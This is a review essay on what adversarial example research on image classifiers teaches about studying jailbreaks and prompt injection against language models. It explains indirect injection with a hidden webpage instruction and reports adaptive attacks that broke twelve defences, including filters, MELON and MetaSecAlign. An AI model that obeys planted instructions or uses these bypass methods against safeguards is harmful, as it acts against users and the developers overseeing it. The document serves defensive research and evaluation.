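# Lessons from Adversarial Example Research in the Study of Language Model Jailbreaks and Prompt Injection

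## What adversarial example research studied and what its critics concluded

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake. Spammers were misspelling words to get past email filters long before such inputs had a name, but the study of adversarial examples became a large research field only after 2013. That year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a neural network would mislabel photographs it had previously labelled correctly after changes to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Thousands of papers followed, most proposing new attacks on neural networks or new defences against them. By 2018, some of the people who had built the field had published doubts that it made any real system safer.

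Those doubts matter again because much of the research since 2022 has focused on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and on two kinds of attack on them, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Researchers disagree about whether this newer work has repeated the earlier mistakes or has returned to the way computer security specialists think.

### The basic terms

Suppose a student wants a plant identification app to label a dandelion as a rose. A photograph altered to cause this error is an adversarial example. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and resources. This attacker wants one particular wrong label, doesn't know how the app works internally, can upload twenty photographs a day and will spend only one evening on it. White-box access would let the student download the model and inspect its parameters (the numbers it learned in training). An attacker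 who sees only the label returned for each photograph has black-box access. Many real cases fall between the two.

A developer might defend an image classifier with a filter that blurs every photograph before the model classifies it. Retesting with photographs that fooled the unfiltered model shows only whether those old attacks still work. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. In this example, it would be a new photograph that the model still misclassifies as a rose after blurring.

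A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a language model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a player might talk a quiz chatbot into revealing an answer early when it is meant to refuse. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that it acts against what the user intends or what the application is meant to do. It is direct when the user places the instructions, for instance by pasting into a translation app a paragraph that tells the model to write a limerick instead. It is indirect when a third party plants them. For example, the owner of a recipe website might hide a line on a page asking AI systems to compliment the cook's cat. When a visitor asks an assistant to summarise the recipe, the summary includes praise for the cat. The visitor is the victim, despite having done nothing unusual. This example is harmless, but many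 assistants now work as agents, which act through tools such as email, a browser or a code runner, and planted instructions can also affect what they do with those tools.

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that designers of military ciphers should assume the attacker knows the design, a principle the security field still uses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, applies it to machine learning. A defence may keep some limited piece of information secret, but its threat model should otherwise assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of how the defence works. Part of the reason is that a model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box attackers, who know less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

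### The standard image problem

Most of the early research worked on a single mathematical problem. Write x for an image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and y for its correct label. Let f(x) be the label that the model gives, and let L be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker adds a change δ, one small number for each pixel value, and looks for the worst change within a size limit ε:

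δ′ = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, a fixed mathematical measure of size, and the result is a norm-bounded perturbation. Several norms were in use. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed at all. A common setting was an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 steps out of 256. The researcher repeats the search for every image in a test set and reports the share that the model now gets wrong:

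error under attack = average over the test set of 1[f(x + δ′) ≠ y]

where the bracket counts 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Papers often give the complement, the share still right, under the name robust accuracy. A close variant turns the question round and asks for the smallest δ that changes the label at all. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still sets out the problem that way.

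A limit on δ keeps the altered image valid or unnoticed. As *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out, it also lets researchers compare defences under the same conditions. If the limit is small enough, an altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, so the correct label carries over and nobody has to look at the thousands of new images.

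Finding the worst δ is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Researchers therefore use approximate searches. They usually compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss fastest, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. If the search finds nothing, either no harmful change exists within the limit or the search missed it, and the score counts both cases as robust. If 60 of 100 test images have a harmful change within the limit and a weak search finds it for only 20 of them, the paper reports 80% robust accuracy when the true figure is 40%. This error always overstates robustness, so a defence that does nothing except make the search fail will score very well.

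### How the evaluations failed

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted to ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers and had no mathematical proof. It excluded two defences that had such proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine scored well because of what the paper calls obfuscated gradients. Some contained a step, such as rounding, that has no useful gradient. Some added randomness, so that a gradient from one run misled the attacker about the next. Others chained so many computations together that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew extremely large. Athalye and his co-authors built attacks that got around each obstacle, and they defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, all within the threat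 model each defence had originally stated.

Two of the cases show how large the gap could be. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a coarse string of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which teaches a model to correctly label adversarial examples generated during training, and measured 80% accuracy at the 0.031 limit with their own attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training alone holds at about 50%, so the encoding had weakened the model, although the published score suggested a big gain. The second defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they considered a search over more of the random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such a search, and accuracy fell to zero.

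The two defences that held up both relied on adversarial training, and their accuracy under attack was modest. On small colour images, one reached 47% at the usual limit on how much an attack may change the image, and the other reached 15% at about half that limit. A standard undefended network classifies about 95% of such images correctly when they have not been altered.

The flawed evaluations had shown warning signs. A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the defence, can do anything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that scores better against white-box attacks than against black-box attacks has been badly tested. An attack with no size limit should succeed every time, since it can replace the image with a different one. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty. Athalye and colleagues also advised defenders to finish a defence and specify it completely before attempting an adaptive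 attack on it. Defenders have the harder task because they must argue that no attack works, and one successful attack is enough to prove them wrong.

They also argued that capping the attacker's computation, for example at a few thousand search steps, is not meaningful. If two defences are otherwise equally robust, one is not more robust because adversarial examples take ten seconds to generate against it instead of one.

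Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defence proposals that the ICLR paper and two others by Carlini and Wagner had overturned between them. Language model defences saw a similar series of reversals in 2025. Gilmer and his co-authors thought the field measured badly, but that its bigger problem was measuring the wrong thing.

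### Whether anyone needed an invisible change

Justin Gilmer and four co-authors at Google Brain and Princeton reviewed papers on defences against adversarial examples and repeatedly found the same rules. The attacker receives a random image from the test data and may change it only by a limited amount, as measured by a norm. Well over fifty papers used these rules, and many cited security as their motivation. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real-world attackers would be bound by them.

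"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" begins with questions that apply to any threat model: whether the attacker needs a specific error or just any error, how much the attacker knows, who moves first, and whether the game repeats. If it repeats, the defender can learn from earlier attacks, as a spam filter learns from yesterday's spam. If the attackers must commit to a method first, the defender can train against whatever they produce. Most defence papers assumed a defender who moves first and must withstand everything afterwards, which is much harder. The paper's argument depends most on what the attacker is free to submit, and it distinguishes five degrees of freedom.

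| What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the starting point | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a change that no person can detect | Chance | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation: any change, however visible, that leaves the content intact | Chance | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input: anything that would look genuine to a person | The attacker | Banned visitors who disguise themselves from a face recognition camera while guards patrol |
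| Content-constrained input: anything that carries a certain payload | The attacker | Email spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |

People who watch an illegal stream of a boxing match are on the attacker's side. They put up with odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight, and pirates do use large, obvious alterations of that sort. Spammers have even more freedom because they can draw the whole message from scratch instead of staying close to an original image. Assuming that attackers cannot make visible changes is therefore unrealistic in both cases.

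Only the first row resembles the standard problem, and for that row Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling example of a real product, service or system that somebody would want to attack and where the change had to be undetectable. A subtler change would often help by giving the attacker deniability or a few more weeks before anyone notices, but an attacker who could not manage it would use a cruder one. Gilmer and colleagues left open the possibility that an example might turn up later.

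Even for that row, the norm is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet the change is large by every norm in use. Images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also range from nearly identical to plainly damaged.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. Papers on adversarial examples often opened with the danger that someone might alter one so that a self-driving car misreads it. Doing this subtly takes skill and a lot of work, and it may fail against the particular model in the car. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. People already knock signs over and wind blows them down, so a car has to cope with a missing stop sign whether or not anyone is attacking it. The car's control system handles this, not the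 image classifier. Making the classifier resist tiny perturbations is not worthwhile if it then misreads more ordinary signs.

Other standard examples were also unconvincing. A driver gains little from a number plate that fools only a traffic camera's software, because a person can review the photograph and a disputed fine goes to court. A spray that ruins the photograph defeats both the software and the reviewer. Someone who tries to defraud a bank with an altered cheque faces a teller who may compare the image with the amount. In each case the attacker has an easier method that does not depend on the model, and Gilmer and colleagues took that as a sign that the game had left out something important about the system.

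They also ran a small experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where the strongest defence at the time had withstood every attack within its ℓ∞ limit. When they kept the digits legible and changed only the empty background, by any amount, the defended model got every image wrong. In a cruder test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six tries to make the model err. Neither result counts against the defence's robustness within the ℓ∞ limit, but they show that years of progress within that limit had brought very little robustness outside it, even for simple digits.

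An even simpler attacker submits unmodified images until the model misclassifies one. Many of the defences raised the model's error rate on ordinary images, which made it more vulnerable to this attack.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, disagreed with some of this. He had co-written the 2013 paper and helped introduce the norm-bounded problem, which he and his colleagues meant as an easily scored toy problem whose solutions they hoped would carry over to harder ones. In passages that the paper marks as his own view, he argued that the number of errors matters little for security. What matters is whether an error is easy to find, repeats reliably and appears in many models at once, as errors from small perturbations do. He also defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might bear on security later. On the narrower question of deployment, he wanted figures on how often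 attackers appear. A graph in the paper shows that, for one robust model, the ordinary model does better overall if attackers account for less than 7.1% of inputs.

The paper recommended that researchers who claim a security benefit start from at least one real system and an attacker with reasons to attack it. Others could study small perturbations to understand how neural networks learn, but should state that purpose. The paper also observed that adversarial example research had developed with little reference to older work on spam and malware, where questions about real systems and attackers' motives were routine.

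### What practitioners saw

Gilmer and his co-authors called their scenarios sketches and admitted that they did not know all the details of the systems they described. Over the next five years, people with access to such systems took up the argument. In the talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Microsoft researcher Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 adversarial ML papers in six years, and also cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their models.

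Working inside Microsoft with full access, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined deployed systems with millions of users for *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020). They agreed that the usual kind of adversarial example was not a significant concern for such systems, because most relevant attackers cannot make tiny adjustments to the pixels that reach the model, and those who can have no need to keep them tiny. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. One model would fail to reject an invalid input, the next would process it anyway, and the error would carry through to later stages. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed this.

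Evtimov and colleagues also noticed that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even with complete knowledge of the software and the models. This suggests that a system could defend itself by refusing to answer after several suspicious inputs, a defence with no counterpart in the standard image problem. It fits an idea from the 1970s that security engineers call work factor, which is to make breaking in take more effort than it is worth. Evtimov and colleagues argued that benchmarks leave this out, since robust accuracy is measured on the assumption that an attacker's abilities never change. Their findings fit awkwardly with Kerckhoffs's principle. They accepted the argument that secrets leak, but found that designers preferred to keep the workings of their systems obscure, and conceded that publishing a model's parameters makes stronger attacks possible.

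*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) gives the most direct evidence of what attackers do. The team, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that then held over 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion", the security term for getting malicious input past a detector, returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The team then obtained a month of records from a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers inspected about half of them by eye to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples.

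They found low-tech methods, including blurred or cropped logos, company names in an unusual style, and pages with no company name at all. Phishers have used such methods for decades to confuse software that reads text in images, and nothing in the 100 pages suggested that attackers had used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues admitted that they could not rule gradients out, because a finished page does not reveal how it was made. The sample also included only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector give a wrong answer with high confidence. Still, the simple methods clearly worked some of the time, which gives attackers little reason to use gradients.

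More recent work mostly repeats the point without reporting new incidents. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects intruders in computer networks, states, citing earlier research, that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system.

The same 2022 paper described how Facebook fights spam, which helps explain why an attack that works on a model may fail against a whole system. A post passes through four layers. The first checks whether a script is doing the posting, the second whether the account is fake or stolen, and the third whether it behaves like a spammer's account. Only the fourth examines the content, using the deep learning classifiers that academics like to attack. The black-box attacker in research papers, who submits thousands of variants and studies each verdict, would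 trigger the first layer almost immediately. Spammers who get blocked usually cannot tell which layer caught them. The site may ban the account, remove the post, require the user to solve a puzzle, or wait and watch, and it may treat the same post differently on different days. Apruzzese and colleagues added that complexity does not guarantee security, and that experts using simple methods do get past elaborate detectors.

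The four leading computer security conferences accepted 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and only 20% ran experiments on a real machine learning system. The papers also used terms inconsistently. Some gave a "white-box" attacker the training data while others withheld it, and one team's "gray-box" attacker knew as much as another team's white-box one. The researchers who reviewed these papers criticized what the work as a whole left unexamined, though they did not think the individual papers were wrong. They also noted that more papers had begun to give attackers realistic limits.

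Cost was one of the neglected matters. More than a quarter of the 88 papers did not mention economics at all, and in slides for a talk on the same study Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) reported that just three put a figure in dollars on anything. The usual measure was the number of queries, the inputs that an attacker sends to the model. A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors shows what queries miss. Four teams achieved a perfect score:

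| Final rank | Queries | What is known of the effort |
|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Two people with deep knowledge of web pages; finished on day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | One person; finished on day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

The winning team used the fewest queries, slightly fewer than the second team and far fewer than the fourth, but took the most calendar time of the four. Calendar time overstates how slow the winners were, because they said they had held back to see how their rivals were doing, and nobody logged working hours. Still, an attacker who pays for expert time and gets queries free would probably copy the fourth-place team.

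It remained unclear how often outsiders have the access to a model that white-box research assumes. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who worked on AI in industry. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders could reach both the model and its inputs, as white-box evasion requires. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model itself was not required. Query limits also differed from what researchers had assumed. In 36.5% of cases outsiders could send no queries, roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about the same share set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the rarest of the moderate budgets, yet eight of the eleven black-box attacks in the overview that the team used for comparison needed a number of queries in that range.

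That mismatch is less serious than it looks, because an attack that takes 500 queries also works wherever 5,000 are allowed, and nearly a quarter of respondents allowed more than 1,000. Grosse and colleagues concluded that every type of attack they examined was possible somewhere in their sample, but that research had assumed too much in the attacker's favor on the details. The survey measured access to systems rather than attacks on them. It also describes the period before language models took over, because it excluded people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT.

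What a company should do with all this is partly arithmetic, and Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, wrote it down. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy that the company gives up by switching to a robust model. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs on attackers' inputs no more often than on anyone else's. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

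z = A × p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs come from attackers, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate, a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. Robust models of the time usually lost much more than that, and training one could take a hundred to a thousand times as much computation. Raff and colleagues advised most companies not to use robust models and to look for protection elsewhere in the system.

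They acknowledged that the result depends heavily on the assumed costs. An attacker who tricks a bank's model into approving a loan may move the money abroad, and the bank then loses far more than it would on an honest customer's mistake. If a successful attack costs a hundred times as much as an ordinary error and the other numbers stay the same, a loss of about 48 percentage points becomes tolerable, and even a fairly poor robust model is worth having. The case against robust models therefore held only for systems that few people attack and where a successful attack does limited damage, which in 2023 described a great many image classifiers.

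### Five lessons

The critics differ in emphasis, but their complaints and the strengths of the work they criticized can be summarized as five requirements for any research on attacks, including attacks on language models.

1. Name a realistic attacker. Say who would do this, what they would gain, and why they would not take an easier route, as the vandal does with the stop sign.
2. Test adaptively. Attack the finished defence with methods that someone built for it, and treat survival against older attacks as weak evidence.
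3. Test the whole system. A model's error may be harmless once other software has dealt with it, and a system may fail while every model in it works as intended.
4. Count the attacker's cost, in money, computation, queries and expert time.
5. Keep the problem defined well enough to measure, so that two laboratories can obtain the same number and a third can show that it is wrong.

Adversarial example research mostly got the fifth right. Athalye and colleagues could overturn seven defences in one paper because each defence came with an exact limit, a data set and a stated accuracy. Vaguer claims would have been harder to refute. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged that clear rules had made follow-up research easy, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* applies the lesson to language models.

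The demands can also conflict. Measuring the resources an attack requires is in tension with the objection to capping an attacker's computation, although a researcher can report those resources without excluding attacks that require a lot of them. The conflict between the fifth lesson and the first is more serious. A realistic attacker changes whatever is convenient, and no formula can determine whether cropped footage of a boxing match still counts as the same match or whether a disguise looks suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues wanted new measures for such cases but expected them to be difficult to build, partly because the best automatic methods for judging whether two images have the same content were neural networks, which an attacker could fool. As a stopgap, they proposed agreeing on families of alterations that preserve the content, withholding some of them during training, and testing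 on those. This produces a numerical result, but the result doesn't support any claim about attackers who think of other alterations.

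## The view that language model research repeated the old mistakes

Of the five lessons, adaptive testing had the best evidence behind it, from the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field dropped this lesson as soon as it moved from images to text. The paper describes jailbreaks and prompt injection as the "exact same adversarial machine learning problems" that researchers had studied for a decade, and says defenders went back to testing their defences against attacks that were not tailored to them. The paper's fourteen authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Nicholas Carlini had also co-written the 2018 study.

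### From pixels to text

In 2023 researchers began applying the automated searches from image research to language models. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing text searches on Vicuna, a chatbot tuned to avoid toxic output. The better search made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic word or phrase in at most 8% of cases, so the model looked robust. The team then turned to cases where brute force had shown that a successful input existed, and the searches failed there too. The low success rate was therefore due to weak searches, as it had been for many image classifiers.

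Adversarial inputs are harder to find in text than in images. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, and the gradient shows whether that helps, but text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. The old image methods worked easily on chatbots that also accept pictures. Carlini and colleagues guessed that better text searches would give attackers the same control through text. They said they mostly had no practical attacker in mind and wanted to measure the models' worst-case behaviour.

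*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the better search a month later. The team ran it on freely available models and got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. The resulting attacks also worked on commercial chatbots whose internals the team could not access, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Zou and colleagues wondered whether the "arms race" over images would repeat itself. They noted that hardly anyone used the best image defences in practice, because these required more computation, reduced accuracy and held only against a narrowly defined attack.

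Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) gave the most specific warning, in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. Image defences had often failed against standard attacks that predated them, partly because good testing practice spread slowly. They wanted rules for language models before the same thing happened again. They argued that a paper should state, for example, how much of the input the attacker controls, how many tokens the attacker may change, and whether the goal is one exact output or any harmful one. It should also restrict the attacker as little as possible, because a defence built for a narrowly restricted attacker tends to fail against a less restricted one.

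Schwinn and colleagues already had an example in a defence against the attack by Zou's team, published only a month after the attack and backed by a mathematical guarantee. The defence cut each message into all its possible fragments, showed every fragment to a second language model, and refused if any looked harmful. The guarantee assumed that the attacker's request would contain wording the second model could recognise as harmful. In considerably less than a day, Schwinn and colleagues produced an attack to which that assumption did not apply. They did not present this as a full evaluation, since the defence's code was not yet public. But the defence's proof covered only one kind of attacker, a fault it shared with many image defences.

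*Revisiting JBShield* (2026), which is about a jailbreak defence that needed rebuilding, also describes the defeat of Circuit Breakers, a method that trains a model to resist jailbreaks. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler made three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation and defeated both released versions in every test case. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in early 2025 Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection with adaptive attacks and got past each one more than half the time.

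### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues went further and attacked twelve defences chosen to cover a wide range of techniques, which they sorted into four families. Prompting defences add instructions that remind the model of its task. Training defences adjust the model's parameters using examples of attacks. Filters are separate, smaller models that inspect the main model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

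They also used four kinds of attacker, all of which repeatedly propose an input, score the result, keep what looks promising and revise it. The first used gradients, as in image research. The second was a language model trained on the scores its inputs received. The third was a search in which a language model rewrote the best inputs found so far, with a limit of 800 queries per test case. The fourth was a human competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team picked the automated attack that seemed most likely to succeed.

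The usual measure is the attack success rate, which here means the share of test cases in which the attack works. The comparison below shows results from weaker tests alongside those from adaptive attacks. Most of the weaker tests used a static benchmark, a fixed set of attacks collected before the defence existed. The tests of the four filters used Gemini-2.5 Pro as the protected model, and those of MELON used Llama-3.3 70B.

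| Defence | What it does | Weaker test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in untrusted text | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
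| Model Armor | Filter, sold by Google | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time on a dummy task and compares its actions | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The other three defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% to 98% of the time against RPO, which adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart.

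MELON illustrates Kerckhoffs's principle because its protection depends partly on the attacker not knowing the dummy task. The search reached a 76% success rate without any information about the defence, because some of its inputs happened to work in the real run but not in the second one. Once the team gave the search MELON's paper and code, it soon found a systematic way to produce such inputs.

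PIGuard resisted attacks best of the twelve defences, but it also interfered with legitimate work. The team ran most of the prompt injection tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. Gemini-2.5 Pro completed 74% of the ordinary tasks there without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. A filter that blocks about half of the legitimate work will block some attacks as well, and Nasr and colleagues doubted that the extra resistance would survive once the filter was tuned to interfere less. Many of the successful inputs did not look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also catch a lot of ordinary text.

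The detailed results complicate the headline finding a little, because static success rates depended heavily on the model under the defence. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, static attacks got past Spotlighting 28% of the time, against 30% with no defence, so even the weak test gave little reason to trust Spotlighting on that model. Perhaps the paper's strongest evidence against static testing is that static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases when the model had none. A developer who added a useless defence to GPT-5 Mini and ran the static benchmark could have reported perfect security.

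The search did worst against GPT-5 Mini, succeeding 47% of the time when Spotlighting was added and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believed more attempts would raise these rates, but they did not run them.

### People against automated search

The participants in the competition did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and try again. Both the participants and the automated search attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded in 69% of them within its 800 queries, while the participants together succeeded in all 29.

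The paper acknowledges that this comparison is lopsided. The participants collectively beat the search, but hundreds of them worked independently for prize money, and a challenge counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The search got a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 challenges. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the search beat the other two. The evidence that a skilled individual beats the search therefore comes from one person.

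Most individual submissions also failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini-2.5 Pro without the defence and 0.4% with it. But participants did better against several defended models than against the same models undefended. These rates are hard to interpret because the participants included experts, beginners and people who submitted the same thing repeatedly. The competition also tested each defence with only one pair of user task and attacker's goal.

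Nasr and colleagues drew four lessons. First, small static tests are misleading, and defences that report almost no successful attacks on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Second, automated attacks are useful, but surviving them is little evidence that a defence is robust, and developers should not use them as a training target. Third, human attackers still find attacks that automated methods miss, so the inventors of a defence should try to break it by hand and make it easy for others to try. Fourth, judge models, the language models often used to decide whether an attack worked, are unreliable, and the team checked its own successful attacks manually.

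### Why training on known attacks generalises badly

Training on attacks sounds like the obvious remedy, and the two image defences that survived in 2018 did rely on adversarial training. What matters is where the training attacks come from. Let θ be the model's parameters, x an ordinary input, a an attack added to it, and L the loss, which is high when the model does what the attacker wants. A developer with a fixed collection of attacks A solves this problem:

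choose θ to minimise the average of L(θ; x, a), over the attacks a in A

Adversarial training solves a harder one:

choose θ to minimise the average over x of [max L(θ; x, a), over every a the attacker may use]

The maximum inside the brackets depends on θ, so each time the model improves, the worst attack against it changes and the developer has to search again. If the developer trains on a fixed collection of attacks instead, the model only has to handle those attacks, and it can do so by learning some feature they share. According to Nasr and colleagues, research on images had already shown that models trained on attacks computed in advance failed quickly against adaptive ones, and that only searching inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness, limited to the kinds of attack in the search.

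The shared feature can be as crude as an instruction's position in the text. SecAlign, a language model defence that preceded Meta-SecAlign, always placed its practice injections at the end of a document. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that a model trained this way had learned to ignore the last instruction it read, whoever had written it. When the user's request came last, the model returned an empty answer. It completed 6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 60% before the training. Moving half of the practice injections to the beginning removed most of this problem, but the practice attacks were still simple and fixed.

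Poor generalisation is especially harmful in security, because an attacker will look for an attack that the training left out and keep using it. By contrast, a model that recognises most kinds of bird is useful even if it fails on a few.

### Whether testing had become worse

Nasr and colleagues claim that the testing of language model defences is "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. They say many developers reuse a fixed set of prompts that worked on older models, while others run a general-purpose automated attack with a small budget and without adapting it to the defence.

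The comparison with 2018 gives the claim some support. The developers of thermometer encoding at least attacked their own defended model, though their attack was too weak, whereas a developer who replays old jailbreaks has not searched for weaknesses in the new defence at all. But the claim is about a whole field, and the paper supports it with eight examples of work that used fixed prompts and a few that used unadapted searches. Nobody counted how many defence papers in either period ran adaptive tests. The twelve broken defences can't show how common such tests were, since the team selected them for variety. The 2018 study had a more representative sample because it covered every defence of a certain type at one conference.

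The defenders had probably not forgotten the earlier research, either. David Wagner, the third author of the 2018 study, helped develop both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote StruQ and then led the automated search in the paper that attacked MetaSecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues offer a better explanation themselves. In most of computer security, experts find the best attacks by hand, with software to help. Image research was an exception because a simple program that needed little computing power could break most defences better than any person. Researchers who moved on to language models expected the same and built similar automated attacks on text. These were slow and unreliable. One widely used search takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

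Later measurements support this view. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared gradient search with search guided by another language model on 80 pairs of tasks in AgentDojo. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gradient search succeeded 24.1% of the time and model-guided search 45.2%. Attacks found on small models also failed to transfer to GPT-5, although transfer to commercial chatbots had been the most alarming result of 2023. A developer who ran the standard gradient attack would therefore have seen encouraging results and been wrong to trust them. Researchers had again treated a failed search as evidence of safety, partly because they were still using the tools of adversarial example research.

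### How far the twelve results reach

Nasr and colleagues limited the conclusions they drew from their experiments. The twelve defences had no common test, so the team mostly followed each defence's original procedure, and attack success rates of 71% against one defence and 96% against another do not show that the first is stronger. They tested most defences alone, while a company would normally combine several. They reported that combinations of filters also failed, but considered a filter a reasonable part of a larger defence because it takes few resources to add and stops unsophisticated attackers. They gave the attacker ample computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and left the resources needed to break it for others to study.

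They also left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so that nothing in the text can add a step to the plan. The team excluded these because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and noted that such defences suit only some tasks. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues similarly set aside defences with mathematical proofs. Both studies show that defences without a structural guarantee tend to fail, but they are not evidence against defences that have one.

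*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar division when it tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker that made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. Sooner or later, the attacker broke all the defences that left the model to guard its own secrets. The one that held used ordinary application code to check each response before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

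### How defenders responded

Chen and colleagues, who developed MetaSecAlign, concede in a revised version of their paper that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks", and they cite the work that broke it. Most of the paper's tests are still static, but it includes one adaptive gradient attack. On one benchmark of instruction-following tasks, static attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version, while the gradient attack succeeded 47.1% of the time.

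The same research group then built a defence based on this diagnosis. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) searches for attacks during training, generating up to 240 candidates for each example and training on the strongest. It also corrects a fault in MetaSecAlign's training objective, which rewarded safe answers but penalised the model for moving far from its undefended predecessor, even on inputs that contained an injection, where the predecessor behaved badly. An ideal model would answer an injected input as the undefended model answers the same input without the injection. Both inputs are available during training, so the new objective uses the undefended model's answer to the clean input as its reference.

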